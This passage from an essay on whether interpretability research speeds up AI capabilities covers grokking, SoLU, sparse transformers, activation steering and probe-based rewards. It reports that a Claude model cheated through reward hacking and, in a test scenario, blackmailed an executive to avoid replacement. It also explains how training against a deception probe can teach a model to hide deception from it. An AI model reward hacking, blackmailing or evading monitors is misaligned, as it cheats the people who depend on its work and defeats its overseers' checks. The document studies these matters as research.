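Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, tried to shorten the delay directly. The researchers at Seoul National University treated the gradients that adjust each weight as a signal over time, like a sound wave, and guessed that the slowly changing part drives generalisation while the fast part drives memorisation. They therefore amplified the slow part:

μ ← αμ + (1 − α)g,  ĝ = g + λμ

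Here g is the current gradient, μ is a running average of past gradients, and λ sets how much of that average to add. The method takes a few lines of code and enough memory for one extra copy of the model.

On multiplication modulo 97, an ordinary network needed 39,890 steps to reach 95% accuracy on new examples. An earlier version of the method, which averaged the last 100 gradients, needed 2,940. Combining it with weight decay cut the number of steps about 50-fold compared with the ordinary network, but cut running time only about 20-fold because each step took longer. The running-average version also shortened the delay 22-fold on a handwritten-digit task and raised final accuracy from 89.8% to 91.2%.

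These networks were very small. The transformer had 423,000 parameters, and a modest language model with 8 billion is about 19,000 times as large. The other tests used a three-layer digit classifier, a small network for molecules and a two-layer recurrent network for film reviews. Some of these networks grok only under special conditions, such as unusually large starting weights. In those cases Lee and colleagues shortened a delay that researchers had created on purpose and that an engineer could avoid by starting with smaller weights.

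The clock circuit had little influence on this method either. Lee and colleagues cite Nanda and colleagues as related work, for the point that networks learn general patterns slowly, but the method's design comes from signal processing. *NeuralGrok* (2025) describes another approach, in which a small second network learns to transform the gradients so that each update also helps on examples held out of that update. This approach doesn't require knowing which circuit the main network is forming.

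It is also unclear how much grokking matters for language models. Developers usually show a model each text about once, as *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out, so the model has little chance to memorise a fixed set of examples and keep training on them. The text also covers many subjects, and the model has to learn many tasks. Still, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, found a similar delay in grammar. For five grammatical patterns, a model could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones only some time after it had seen the key phrases in them. In-context learning also improves suddenly when a known circuit, induction heads, forms. These cases make it more plausible that lessons from grokking will carry over to large models, but nobody has yet shown that Grokfast makes a large model cheaper to train.

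### When interpretability costs performance

If superposition helps a network, designs that prevent it should make the network worse. Anthropic tested this before it published its toy models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the function that an MLP's neurons apply to their inputs, hoping that more neurons would match a single concept. They replaced the usual function with

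SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Large values now suppress small ones. An input of (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (2, 0, 2, 0), while (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost the same. A feature spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its strength. This creates pressure during training to give each feature its own neuron.

With this change alone, models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance. The researchers recovered it by adding an extra normalisation step after the new function. The resulting models, which had up to 50 billion parameters, performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and the researchers thought the differences were probably random.

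In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of neurons that a person could explain after a minute or two from about 35% to 60%. At 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. The added normalisation may also have let superposition back in, because it enlarges the weak, spread-out signals that SoLU had suppressed. Anthropic later became more pessimistic about its measure of interpretability, because the measure was based only on the texts that activate a neuron most strongly.

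The 30 to 50% penalty is probably the most direct evidence from real language models that superposition is valuable. But the new function also changed the scale of the activity, which can make training harder, so the test isn't clean. The penalty also shows only that a model does worse when it loses superposition, while Liu and colleagues' advice depends on a model doing better when it gets more.

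OpenAI's researchers accepted a much larger penalty in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

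On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. One circuit, which determines whether the model closes a string with a single or double quotation mark, has nine connections. An early layer detects the opening mark and its type, and a later attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

Another circuit computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average, and they found that long lists did make the model close its brackets wrongly. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Studying a circuit can therefore reveal a fault that an engineer might want to fix, although the team used this one to check its explanation and did not try to repair it.

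These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues think better software could reduce this, but that such networks are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They also found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They hope to build a series of these models, up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to study. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies such models and finds that many of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time.

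Drawbacks like these don't simply cancel out the gains in other areas, because developers can still use ordinary models in their products instead of weight-sparse ones. They do make it less likely that interpretable designs will themselves speed up AI progress. Elhage and colleagues recognised that companies would be reluctant to spend millions of dollars more to train an equally good model just because it was easier to understand.

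### How the theories fare on the five tests

Liu and colleagues clearly credit Anthropic, whose toy model they adapt with different data. But they used it to explain a pattern in existing models, and the only architecture they link to their advice predates it. Grokfast has a measured speed-up, but interpretability research on grokking did not determine its design, and the gain is limited to networks that learn unusually late.

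Anthropic designed Softmax Linear Units from an interpretability hypothesis and tested them in large language models against ordinary models of the same size. The units did not improve performance, and without a fix they made it substantially worse. Weight-sparse transformers need at least 100 times as much compute as ordinary transformers with similar performance.

None of the work described here shows **adoption** in a leading model. Private use is possible, particularly because a theory leaves less trace in a finished model than a new kind of layer does. The theory has not yet passed the test of **need** either, because developers had measured scaling laws and tuned weight decay by experiment before anyone explained either through features and circuits. It would pass if it led someone to a training method that such experiments had missed, which the toy models have not yet done.

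## Steering models by their features

A researcher who has found a feature can change a model's behaviour without retraining it, by adding the feature's direction to the residual stream while the model runs. This technique, called steering, is probably the most direct use of interpretability findings so far. It needs no new architecture, and the whole change can be a single list of numbers. If knowing a model's features made it easy to improve the model, we would expect to see that in steering.

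### Adding a direction to the residual stream

Steering starts with a direction v. The usual way to get one is to compare matched texts. To steer a model towards flattery, for instance, researchers collect questions with two answers each, one that flatters the user and one that doesn't. They run the model on both, record the residual stream at a chosen layer and average the differences:

v = (1/N) Σ_i (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)

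Here h_i⁺ is the vector for the flattering answer to question i, and h_i⁻ is the vector for the other answer. Both answers share the question's subject, so it largely cancels out, leaving roughly the difference between flattering and not flattering. Anthropic's persona vectors, which represent character traits, come from a similar comparison. Researchers can also choose a direction from a sparse autoencoder by its label.

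As the model writes, the software changes the stream at that layer:

h′ = h + αv

The strength α sets how far to push the model toward the concept, and a negative α pushes it away. Later layers run as usual on the altered vector.

Some researchers instead hold a feature at a fixed value, which they call clamping. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use this version. If z is the feature's current activity, d its direction and c the target value, clamping amounts to

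h′ = h + (c − z)d

This leaves the rest of the stream unchanged, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so it avoids the loss of quality that comes from running a model on an autoencoder's reconstructions.

The choice of α matters because, in most current models, each layer rescales the stream to a standard length before reading it. If h and v both have length 1 and are at right angles, their sum h + αv has length √(1 + α²), so rescaling shrinks the original content to 1/√(1 + α²) of its size. The original content keeps 89% of its size at α = 0.5, 71% at α = 1, and 32% at α = 3. That content includes the user's question and everything the model has worked out so far, and a strong enough push in any direction will shrink it to almost nothing.

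### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, Anthropic let the public try a steered model. Its researchers had found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or saw a picture of it. According to UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024), the researchers clamped this feature to an artificially high value.

Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes the result. With the feature turned up, the model mentioned the bridge in reply to most questions, even when it wasn't relevant. Asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. If users asked what it imagined it looked like, it was likely to describe the bridge.

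Anthropic kept the model online for 24 hours. It described steering as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activity, unlike prompting a model to play a part or fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Turning up the feature produced the behaviour that researchers expected from its label, which is good evidence that they had identified it correctly. But the steered model was a worse assistant than the original. For example, it recommended a toll bridge to someone with $10 to spend. Anthropic did not measure the model's general ability as part of the demonstration.

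### The bias study

Anthropic measured this five months later in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). The researchers chose 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology, steered with each one at strengths from −20 to 20, and tested the steered models on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions.

Steering between −5 and 5 had little effect on accuracy. Outside that range accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable. The researchers were surprised that this "sweet spot", as they called it, was the same for all 29 features. One possible reason, based on the rescaling argument above, is that a large push crowds out the original content whatever the direction means.

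Within the sweet spot, some features did what their labels suggested. Moving the feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Some also had unexpected effects. A feature that activates in discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the immigration feature changed them by only 3.9%.

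Steering a feature doesn't always have the effect its label suggests, partly because researchers label features by the texts that activate them. A feature that detects discussions of bias, for example, need not reduce bias when someone turns it up. Anthropic concluded that steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

The most useful result came from a feature for considering multiple perspectives. Steering with it at a strength of 5 lowered the overall score on a standard bias test by about 3%, the age bias score by 17%, and the disability bias score by 7%, without reducing accuracy on that test. A feature for neutrality also lowered bias in all nine categories, while possibly reducing accuracy slightly.

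At best, steering caused no loss of capability in this study. Anthropic was looking for damage rather than improvement, and it estimated accuracy from only ten sampled answers per question, so it could have missed a small gain. It also tested only 29 features out of millions. In a small side experiment, prompts changed the model's political answers about as precisely as steering did, so it is unclear whether steering offers anything that a well-written instruction doesn't.

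### Prompting and fine-tuning as rivals

AxBench, a benchmark released in January 2025, compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning. Each method has to make a model include a concept, such as baseball, while following an unrelated instruction, such as a request for a poem. A language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero for any of them gives zero overall. A method therefore can't do well just by making the model repeat the word "baseball".

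Prompting scored highest, averaging about 0.9 on Google's Gemma 2 models. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, scored about 0.6. Steering with features from sparse autoencoders scored below 0.2.

Jørgensen and Hansen partly blame the features' labels. They collected posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, where users tag their posts by topic, and matched features to the tags. They kept the 50 best matches for each forum and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. The selected features steered nearly as well as LoRA, though less well than prompts. Because the researchers kept only the best-matched features, the result doesn't show how well a typical feature steers.

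They also suggest that prompting is an unfair comparison, since developers train these models specifically to follow instructions. That is a reasonable point for someone studying how models represent concepts, but it matters less to a company that wants a better product and can write a prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a form of controlled damage, which makes it less useful in production.

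In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured how much steering harms a model's performance. They tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that automatically chooses features and strengths from a plain description of the desired behaviour. They asked two Llama models 171 MMLU questions while trying to induce 14 behaviours, such as being humorous, concise or empathetic. A language model graded each answer out of 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the behaviour.

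| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no instruction | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1 |
| Llama 8B, prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2 |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3 |
| Llama 70B, no instruction | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5 |
| Llama 70B, prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9 |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4 |

Auto Steer changed the models' behaviour more than prompting did, but it lowered accuracy by 20 points on the small model and more than 13 on the large one. Steering the small model to be humorous cut its accuracy to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair to steering, because the prompts barely changed the large model's behaviour and so were less likely to lower its accuracy. Still, the loss is very large for a modest change in style.

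Careful tuning can reduce the loss. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal. For each case, he chose the strength that changed behaviour most without lowering accuracy on any of three general tests by more than a set limit, then checked that strength on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings both changed behaviour and stayed within the limit. The share rose to 72.7% with a limit of three points and 76.8% with a limit of five.

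A setting passed this strict test only if the pessimistic end of its margin of error stayed within the budget, so some of the failures at the one-point budget probably reflect noise. But settings that passed could still harm abilities that Raj had not protected. He concludes that steering has a usable range that depends on the model, the behaviour and the layer, and is not a "universal control knob".

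Steering has limits in other settings too. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work that found some concepts "anti-steerable", meaning that the steering vector produces the opposite of the intended effect. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) found that sparse autoencoders may help show when a medical model relies on a patient's race, but steering to reduce that reliance helped only marginally in realistic tasks.

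### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reasoned that if sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, they should help with some practical task outside interpretability. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report testing this on detecting harmful requests. Detection reads a model's activity without changing it, but the test is relevant to steering because a direction that detects a concept poorly may not capture that concept well.

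The team trained classifiers on the internal activity of a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, using about 4,000 example prompts. They tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts of different kinds, including some that disguised harmful requests in unfamiliar ways. An ordinary linear probe, which uses the whole activity vector, was nearly perfect even on the new kinds. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit its training examples. One that used about 20 features fitted them but did clearly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

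Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity. On the new prompts it did much worse than one trained on the original activity, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information the task needed. The team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of these results, AxBench and similar findings by other groups.

The autoencoders did help with debugging. They showed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets, which a classifier could have learned instead of harmfulness. A developer could clean up training data the same way, which would slightly improve capabilities. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simple methods without autoencoders could catch such problems about as well.

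### Steering a base model to reason

The results so far concern topics, styles and attitudes, but the best case for a gain in capabilities comes from reasoning. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers turn it into a reasoning model by training it further to write out its working before it answers, which greatly improves its mathematics. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tested how much of that improvement they could reproduce by steering the base model.

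They worked in three steps:

1. They trained a very small sparse autoencoder on a reasoning model's activity, averaged over each sentence it wrote. The autoencoder sorted the sentences into between 5 and 15 categories, such as checking an intermediate result or setting a subgoal.
2. For each category, they trained a steering vector in the base model. They ran the base model on text that the reasoning model had written, found the positions where the two models predicted different next tokens, and adjusted the vector until it made the base model's prediction more like the reasoning model's.
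3. They ran the two models side by side on new problems. Where both predicted the same next token, they kept it. Where the models disagreed, the autoencoder identified the category of reasoning that the reasoning model was using, and the software steered the base model with the vector for that category.

They measured success as the share of the gap that steering closed:

share recovered = (steered − base) / (reasoning − base)

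The table shows three experiments with the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Without steering, it solved about 70% of the GSM8K school problems and 61% of MATH500, a harder set. "Guide" means the reasoning model that supplied the categories and the timing.

| Guide | How developers trained it | GSM8K, steered base (%) | GSM8K, guide (%) | MATH500, steered base (%) | MATH500, guide (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
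| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 95.5 | 97.2 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation of a stronger model | 78.4 | 97.6 | 66.4 | 97.5 |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 77.9 | 97.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 |

Steering closed about 94% of the gap on GSM8K and 60% on MATH500 when the guide had been trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers. Across four such pairs of models and three sets of mathematics problems, it closed an average of about 76%. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for guides trained by imitation, but their results give that average only if QwQ-32B is included. The four pairs with guides trained purely by imitation average about 8%.

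With the guides trained by reinforcement learning, the software steered only about 5 to 12% of the tokens. The choice of vectors also mattered. In two of the model pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, steering with a randomly chosen category recovered 20 to 28%, and random directions of the same length made the base model perform worse than no steering.

### An ability already present

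Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has. They argue that the steering vector for "check the previous result" is the same for every problem, so it can't contain the answer to any of them. If it leads the model to check a calculation correctly, the model must already have been able to check calculations. On this account, the base model acquired this ability in its original training on text but rarely uses it without help.

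This would also explain the weak results for models trained by imitation. A model that copies a stronger model's reasoning may learn steps that its base model never learned, and steering the base model can't produce those steps. Larger base models recovered more of the gap, which fits the idea that they had already learned more of the steps. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method of finding vectors may instead work less well for models trained by imitation.

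The main result is also hard to interpret because the guide decides when to steer, and the timing can be informative. A teacher who says "check that line" at the right moment has told the student where the mistake is. With steering at random positions instead, the smaller of the two pairs did slightly worse than with no steering, and the larger one recovered only 28% of the gap. So the base model may know how to perform the steps, but much of the skill of solving a problem lies in choosing them, and the trained model supplied that skill.

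*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) examines backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of working and tries another. A direction taken from the base model made the reasoning model backtrack, but neither that direction nor one taken from the reasoning model made the base model backtrack. The base model seems to represent something related to backtracking without using it to backtrack. These directions came from comparing activity, while Venhoff and colleagues trained theirs to change the output, so both results can be right. Together they suggest that the base model already contains the raw material for such behavior, and that how much of it counts as an existing ability depends on how hard researchers try to elicit it.

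Whichever account is right, the hybrid takes more compute than the reasoning model alone, because it runs the finished reasoning model alongside the base model. It was also less accurate in 11 of the 12 comparisons with guides trained by reinforcement learning, and in the other it was ahead by less than a point. The experiment explains where an existing gain in capabilities comes from without adding to it.

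### Other attempts to improve reasoning

Researchers have also steered models that can already reason. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that steering made two reasoning models backtrack, express uncertainty or test examples more or less often. More backtracking is useful only if the model was giving up on bad ideas too rarely. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) lists several projects that aim to improve accuracy or efficiency, including one that tries to prevent both overthinking and underthinking by adjusting the steering as the model works.

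*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares steering with fine-tuning on tests that include valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, such as "all mammals can fly, whales are mammals, so whales can fly". Models, like people, tend to reject such arguments. On a score that penalises this bias, Qwen-2.5-7B reached 95.0 in English with steering and 98.6 with fine-tuning. In languages with little training text, the scores were 65.3 and 70.1, while in other widely used languages steering was ahead by less than a point. The steering worked by suppressing the meaning of the words, so it made the models much worse at questions of fact. A developer could switch it on only for logic problems, but would need a way to recognise them.

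*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) discusses a better-performing version of steering, in which researchers train the steering vector itself to improve a model's reasoning. Although such vectors are a very small change to the model, they can match full fine-tuning, and they often keep some of their effect when inserted into closely related models. However, researchers find the vector through training and try to interpret it only afterwards, so the method is better described as a lightweight form of fine-tuning than as an application of something they had learned about the model.

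### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Most of these experiments used small open models. In April 2026 Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was among the leading models when the research began. For each of 171 emotions, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters experiencing it. They averaged the model's activity over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions to get a vector for that emotion. They stress that these vectors do not imply that the model feels anything.

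The researchers first tested whether the vectors affect the model's choices. They asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and turned its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then steered on the words describing half of the activities, with each vector scaled to half the average length of a residual stream vector. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. If two activities had equal scores, raising one by 212 points would lead the model to choose it about 77% of the time.

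Steering also changed how often the model misbehaved. The Decoder reports that the "desperate" vector increased reward hacking, or cheating on a task through a loophole, and that the "calm" vector reduced it. The model's written reasoning sometimes looked methodical even while it cheated under "desperate" steering. In a test scenario where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 did so 22% of the time, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The "desperate" vector raised that rate and the "calm" vector lowered it.

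The reward hacking result comes closest to a gain in capabilities, but a model that cheats less may either solve the problem or fail without cheating. The result therefore shows better behaviour, but not whether the model became a better programmer.

### Style, topic or performance?

Steering passes the test of **credit** more easily than most of the methods in earlier sections, because each vector is based on a claim about what a direction in the model means. It usually passes the test of **design** too, because the finding determines what the software adds to the residual stream. The trained vectors in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* are the main exception, and they are also among the best-performing.

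Steering falls short on the test of **gain**. It can reliably change a model's topic when researchers choose the feature well, but it changes style and attitudes less reliably. Prompting takes fewer resources, does less damage and scored higher on AxBench. In reasoning, Venhoff and colleagues achieved large improvements over the base model. But their method requires a reasoning model, which is the fair comparison, and it did not outperform that model.

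As for **adoption**, Golden Gate Claude was a one-day demonstration. Anthropic's other steering work described here is for studying and testing its models. For example, before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers steered a test model to treat an evaluation as real.

Progress in reasoning did not need steering either. OpenAI and DeepSeek had trained strong reasoning models before Venhoff and colleagues used steering to reproduce part of the improvement in base models. Their explanation, that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use what it already knows, could still save money in future. If it is right, developers might get the same result with less training or by changing far fewer weights. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that their findings could help develop reasoning models more efficiently, and they cite work in which a minimal set of added weights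 recovered 73 to 90% of a reasoning model's performance. They did not train a model this way themselves.

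## Using a model's internals to choose data and guide training

Steering changes a model's internal activity as it runs but not its weights, so the effect ends when the developer switches it off. Training changes the weights, so the effect lasts after the developer stops using the interpretability tool. A company that sells a model therefore has more reason to use a finding in training, because it pays for the tool once and its customers run an ordinary model.

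Developers usually shape what a model learns by choosing the data, training the model, testing it and trying again. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), an essay by its chief scientist Thomas McGrath, proposes using interpretability to see what each example would teach. McGrath's illustration is a text in which a model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at arithmetic and also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the lessons, he compares the gradient g, the signal that training sends back to the residual stream, with the direction d_i of each feature in a sparse autoencoder:

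effect on feature i = average over tokens of z_i (d_i · g)

Here z_i is how active the feature is. Pirate features score highly, but so do features for encouraging language and for phrases that begin with "So". A developer who could pick from this list would keep the arithmetic and drop the rest. McGrath concedes that ordinary methods, such as training on pairs of pirate and plain answers, could fix this toy case.

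### Persona vectors

Anthropic's researchers introduced persona vectors in 2025 to measure and control character traits such as flattery. The process needs only a plain description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Software uses that description to produce responses with and without the trait, then computes the vector from the two groups in the same way as other steering vectors. Other researchers have since made ten such vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions, and found that they could combine traits by adding the vectors.

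Subtracting the vector while the model runs suppresses the trait. According to the textbook, a developer might need to do this because fine-tuning can unintentionally change a model's character. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on customer service transcripts in which the agents praise every customer. The model learns about the company's products, and it may also learn to flatter.

The vector v can reveal this risk before training. The developer runs the model on each transcript, records its activity h at one layer, and measures how far h points in the flattery direction:

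p = (h · v) / |v|

Then the developer does the same for the model's own answers to the same questions. If the transcripts average 4 and the model's own answers average 1, training on the transcripts will probably push the model towards flattery, and the developer can drop the highest-scoring transcripts. But if the vector also responds to ordinary politeness, the developer will throw away useful examples.

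A second method keeps all the data and steers during training. The surprising part is that the developer steers towards the unwanted trait. To see why, let s be the strength of flattery that the model produces, t the strength that fits the transcripts, and α the push. In a simplified version, training adjusts s to minimise

(s + α − t)²

If s starts at 1 and t is 3, training without a push raises s to 3. With a push of 2, the model already fits the transcripts, so s stays at 1, and the model is no more flattering than before once the developer removes the push. With a push of −2, away from flattery, training raises s to 5 to compensate, and the finished model is more flattering than if the developer had done nothing.

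Because the vector is added only during training, the finished model should avoid the loss of accuracy that steering at run time often causes. Any loss of ability would come from the training itself. If the vector overlaps with a useful trait, such as tact, adding it also removes the pressure to learn that trait. The method is meant to stop fine-tuning from adding a fault, so at best it can be expected to leave general benchmark scores unchanged.

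### Rewarding a model with a probe

Reinforcement learning needs a reward. For a mathematics problem, a program can supply one by checking the answer, but checking a biography means looking up every claim, which is slow and expensive. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire tested whether a model's internal activity could supply the reward instead. They tried to reduce hallucinations, or false claims stated as fact, in Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model.

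The method has four steps:

1. Gemma wrote long answers to factual questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out the checkable claims and used web search to label each one as supported or not.
2. The team trained two probes on Gemma's internal activity to reproduce those labels. One finds where a claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that it is false.
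3. When the second probe flags a claim, the software asks Gemma, in a separate prompt, whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and to write a response.
4. Two more probes, which the team trained on Gemini's grades, score these responses. One scores retractions and the other corrections, and reinforcement learning uses the scores as rewards.

If Gemma writes that Marie Curie was born in 1869, for example, a retraction would warn the reader that the date is unreliable, and a correction would change it to 1867. The reward is a product:

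reward = legibility × substance × probe score

The original Gemma scores the first two by reading the response. A response that scores 0.9 on both and 0.8 from the probe gets a reward of about 0.65, while an unreadable response gets almost none, whatever its probe score. This prevents training from producing gibberish that scores well on the probe.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. The team estimates that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. Goodfire's web summary, *Features as Rewards*, gives a lower figure of about $2,500 for all 360 steps, which it says would have paid for only three to five steps with Gemini. The saving applies only to the rewards, since Gemini still had to label the probes' training examples.

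### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that their full system produces 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. In this system, software runs the probes as the model writes, samples 32 responses to each flagged claim, and inserts the best one into the text. The retrained model alone makes 10% fewer false claims. Inserting corrections accounts for another 35 points because the model then avoids building on the errors and becomes more cautious. The last 13 points come from the corrections and retractions themselves.

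About half of the reduction in hallucinations didn't require reinforcement learning. When the team ran the same probes beside the original Gemma and inserted its corrections, hallucinations fell by roughly 30%. The probes caught 56% of the false claims in the trained model's answers. Of the claims they caught, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36%, and handled 42% badly. Gemini also did the final grading, so any consistent mistakes it makes would affect both the training labels and the results, although the team checked samples by hand.

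The comparison that best supports looking inside the model tested two ways of choosing among responses. The team drew 256 responses to each flagged claim from the original Gemma, then picked the best using either the probes or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. The share of successful responses was nearly 15 percentage points higher with the probes. So the model's activity carried information about which answers were right that its ratings did not reflect. To explain this, Goodfire suggests that the model may treat a factual question a bit like fiction, that earlier training may have rewarded fluent confidence, or that the part of the network that checks a fact may connect poorly to the part that writes it.

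### Safer, more capable, or both?

A model can make fewer errors by saying less, which would make it safer to rely on but less useful. Prasad and colleagues ruled this out for the retrained model, which made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 for the original. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the retrained model's answer 50.9% of the time. A model that makes as many claims and gets more of them right is better at answering factual questions, which is a gain in capabilities, and is also less likely to mislead users.

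The gain did not extend to general ability. The average score across ten standard benchmarks changed by 0.02 points. The largest change was on MMLU, which fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, so Goodfire's statement that benchmarks did not suffer is slightly overstated. The tests may also have missed some effects on reasoning, because the original Gemma scored only 23.3% on the MATH problem set in the team's set-up, while Google reports 83.8%.

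The model produced more successful retractions than corrections. A retraction is closer to a pure safety benefit because it only tells the reader not to trust the wrong answer, whereas a correction makes the model more capable by giving the reader the right one.

The technique could extend beyond hallucination to any quality that a model represents internally but that people find laborious to check, turning it into an easily computed reward. Prasad and colleagues want to try it on flattery, and also on making code and written reasoning shorter without losing performance, which would be a clear capabilities gain. A commenter in a 2026 online discussion of such methods thought that developers generally lack enough feedback signals for reinforcement learning. If so, a method that supplies them easily is more useful to developers than the hallucination result alone suggests.

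### The objection: a test the model has practised on

The idea of training on a model's internals is older than Anthropic. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post by another researcher based on long exchanges with Olah, lists it among four ways that interpretability could help. Developers could use interpretability in a loss penalty or reward to give a model feedback on how it reached an answer, much as teachers ask students to show their work. The post also warns that the model might come to look transparent without being so.

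By 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed training models on interpretability signals. He compared interpretability to a test set and told Dwarkesh Patel, "We should never train for interpretability." He also worried that developers who examine a model's internals too often, and adjust their training each time, will gradually fit the model to their interpretability tools. He thought this effect much weaker than that of training on the signal directly, because people make the adjustments by hand and no automatic process is optimising against the test.

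The way training defeats a probe is easiest to see when the probe becomes part of the loss. Suppose a probe estimates the probability of deception as σ(w · h), where w is the direction it reads, and the developer adds this to the ordinary loss with a weight λ:

total loss = L + λ σ(w · h)

The gradient of the added loss term points along w, so every update moves the model's activations away from the only direction the probe measures. Training can reduce this term by making the model stop deceiving, or by making it represent deception in some other direction, which may take a much smaller change to the weights. The probe stops detecting deception in both cases.

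Using the probe's score only as a reward removes that gradient, so training no longer has exact directions for avoiding the probe, but it still favours any behaviour that gets a low score. One critic suspected this could be worse, because the model might learn to evade many probes rather than one.

Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed responses written by the model in training. The model in training could not raise its reward by rearranging its own internal activity, because the reward depended only on the text. This answers much of Amodei's objection but gives up what attracted Olah to the idea. Probes on a frozen copy can be used to judge whether a correction looks right, but not whether the model in training wrote it for the right reasons.

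### The case for researching it

In February 2026 Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, responded to what he saw as a common view in the safety community, that training on internals is "the most forbidden technique". In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he argues that all training optimises some stand-in for the behaviour people want. Developers accept this for a model's answers but not for its written reasoning, and he thinks only experiments can show whether they should accept it for internals. Some goals may also be easier to specify using internals, such as ensuring that a model doesn't behave well only because it is being watched.

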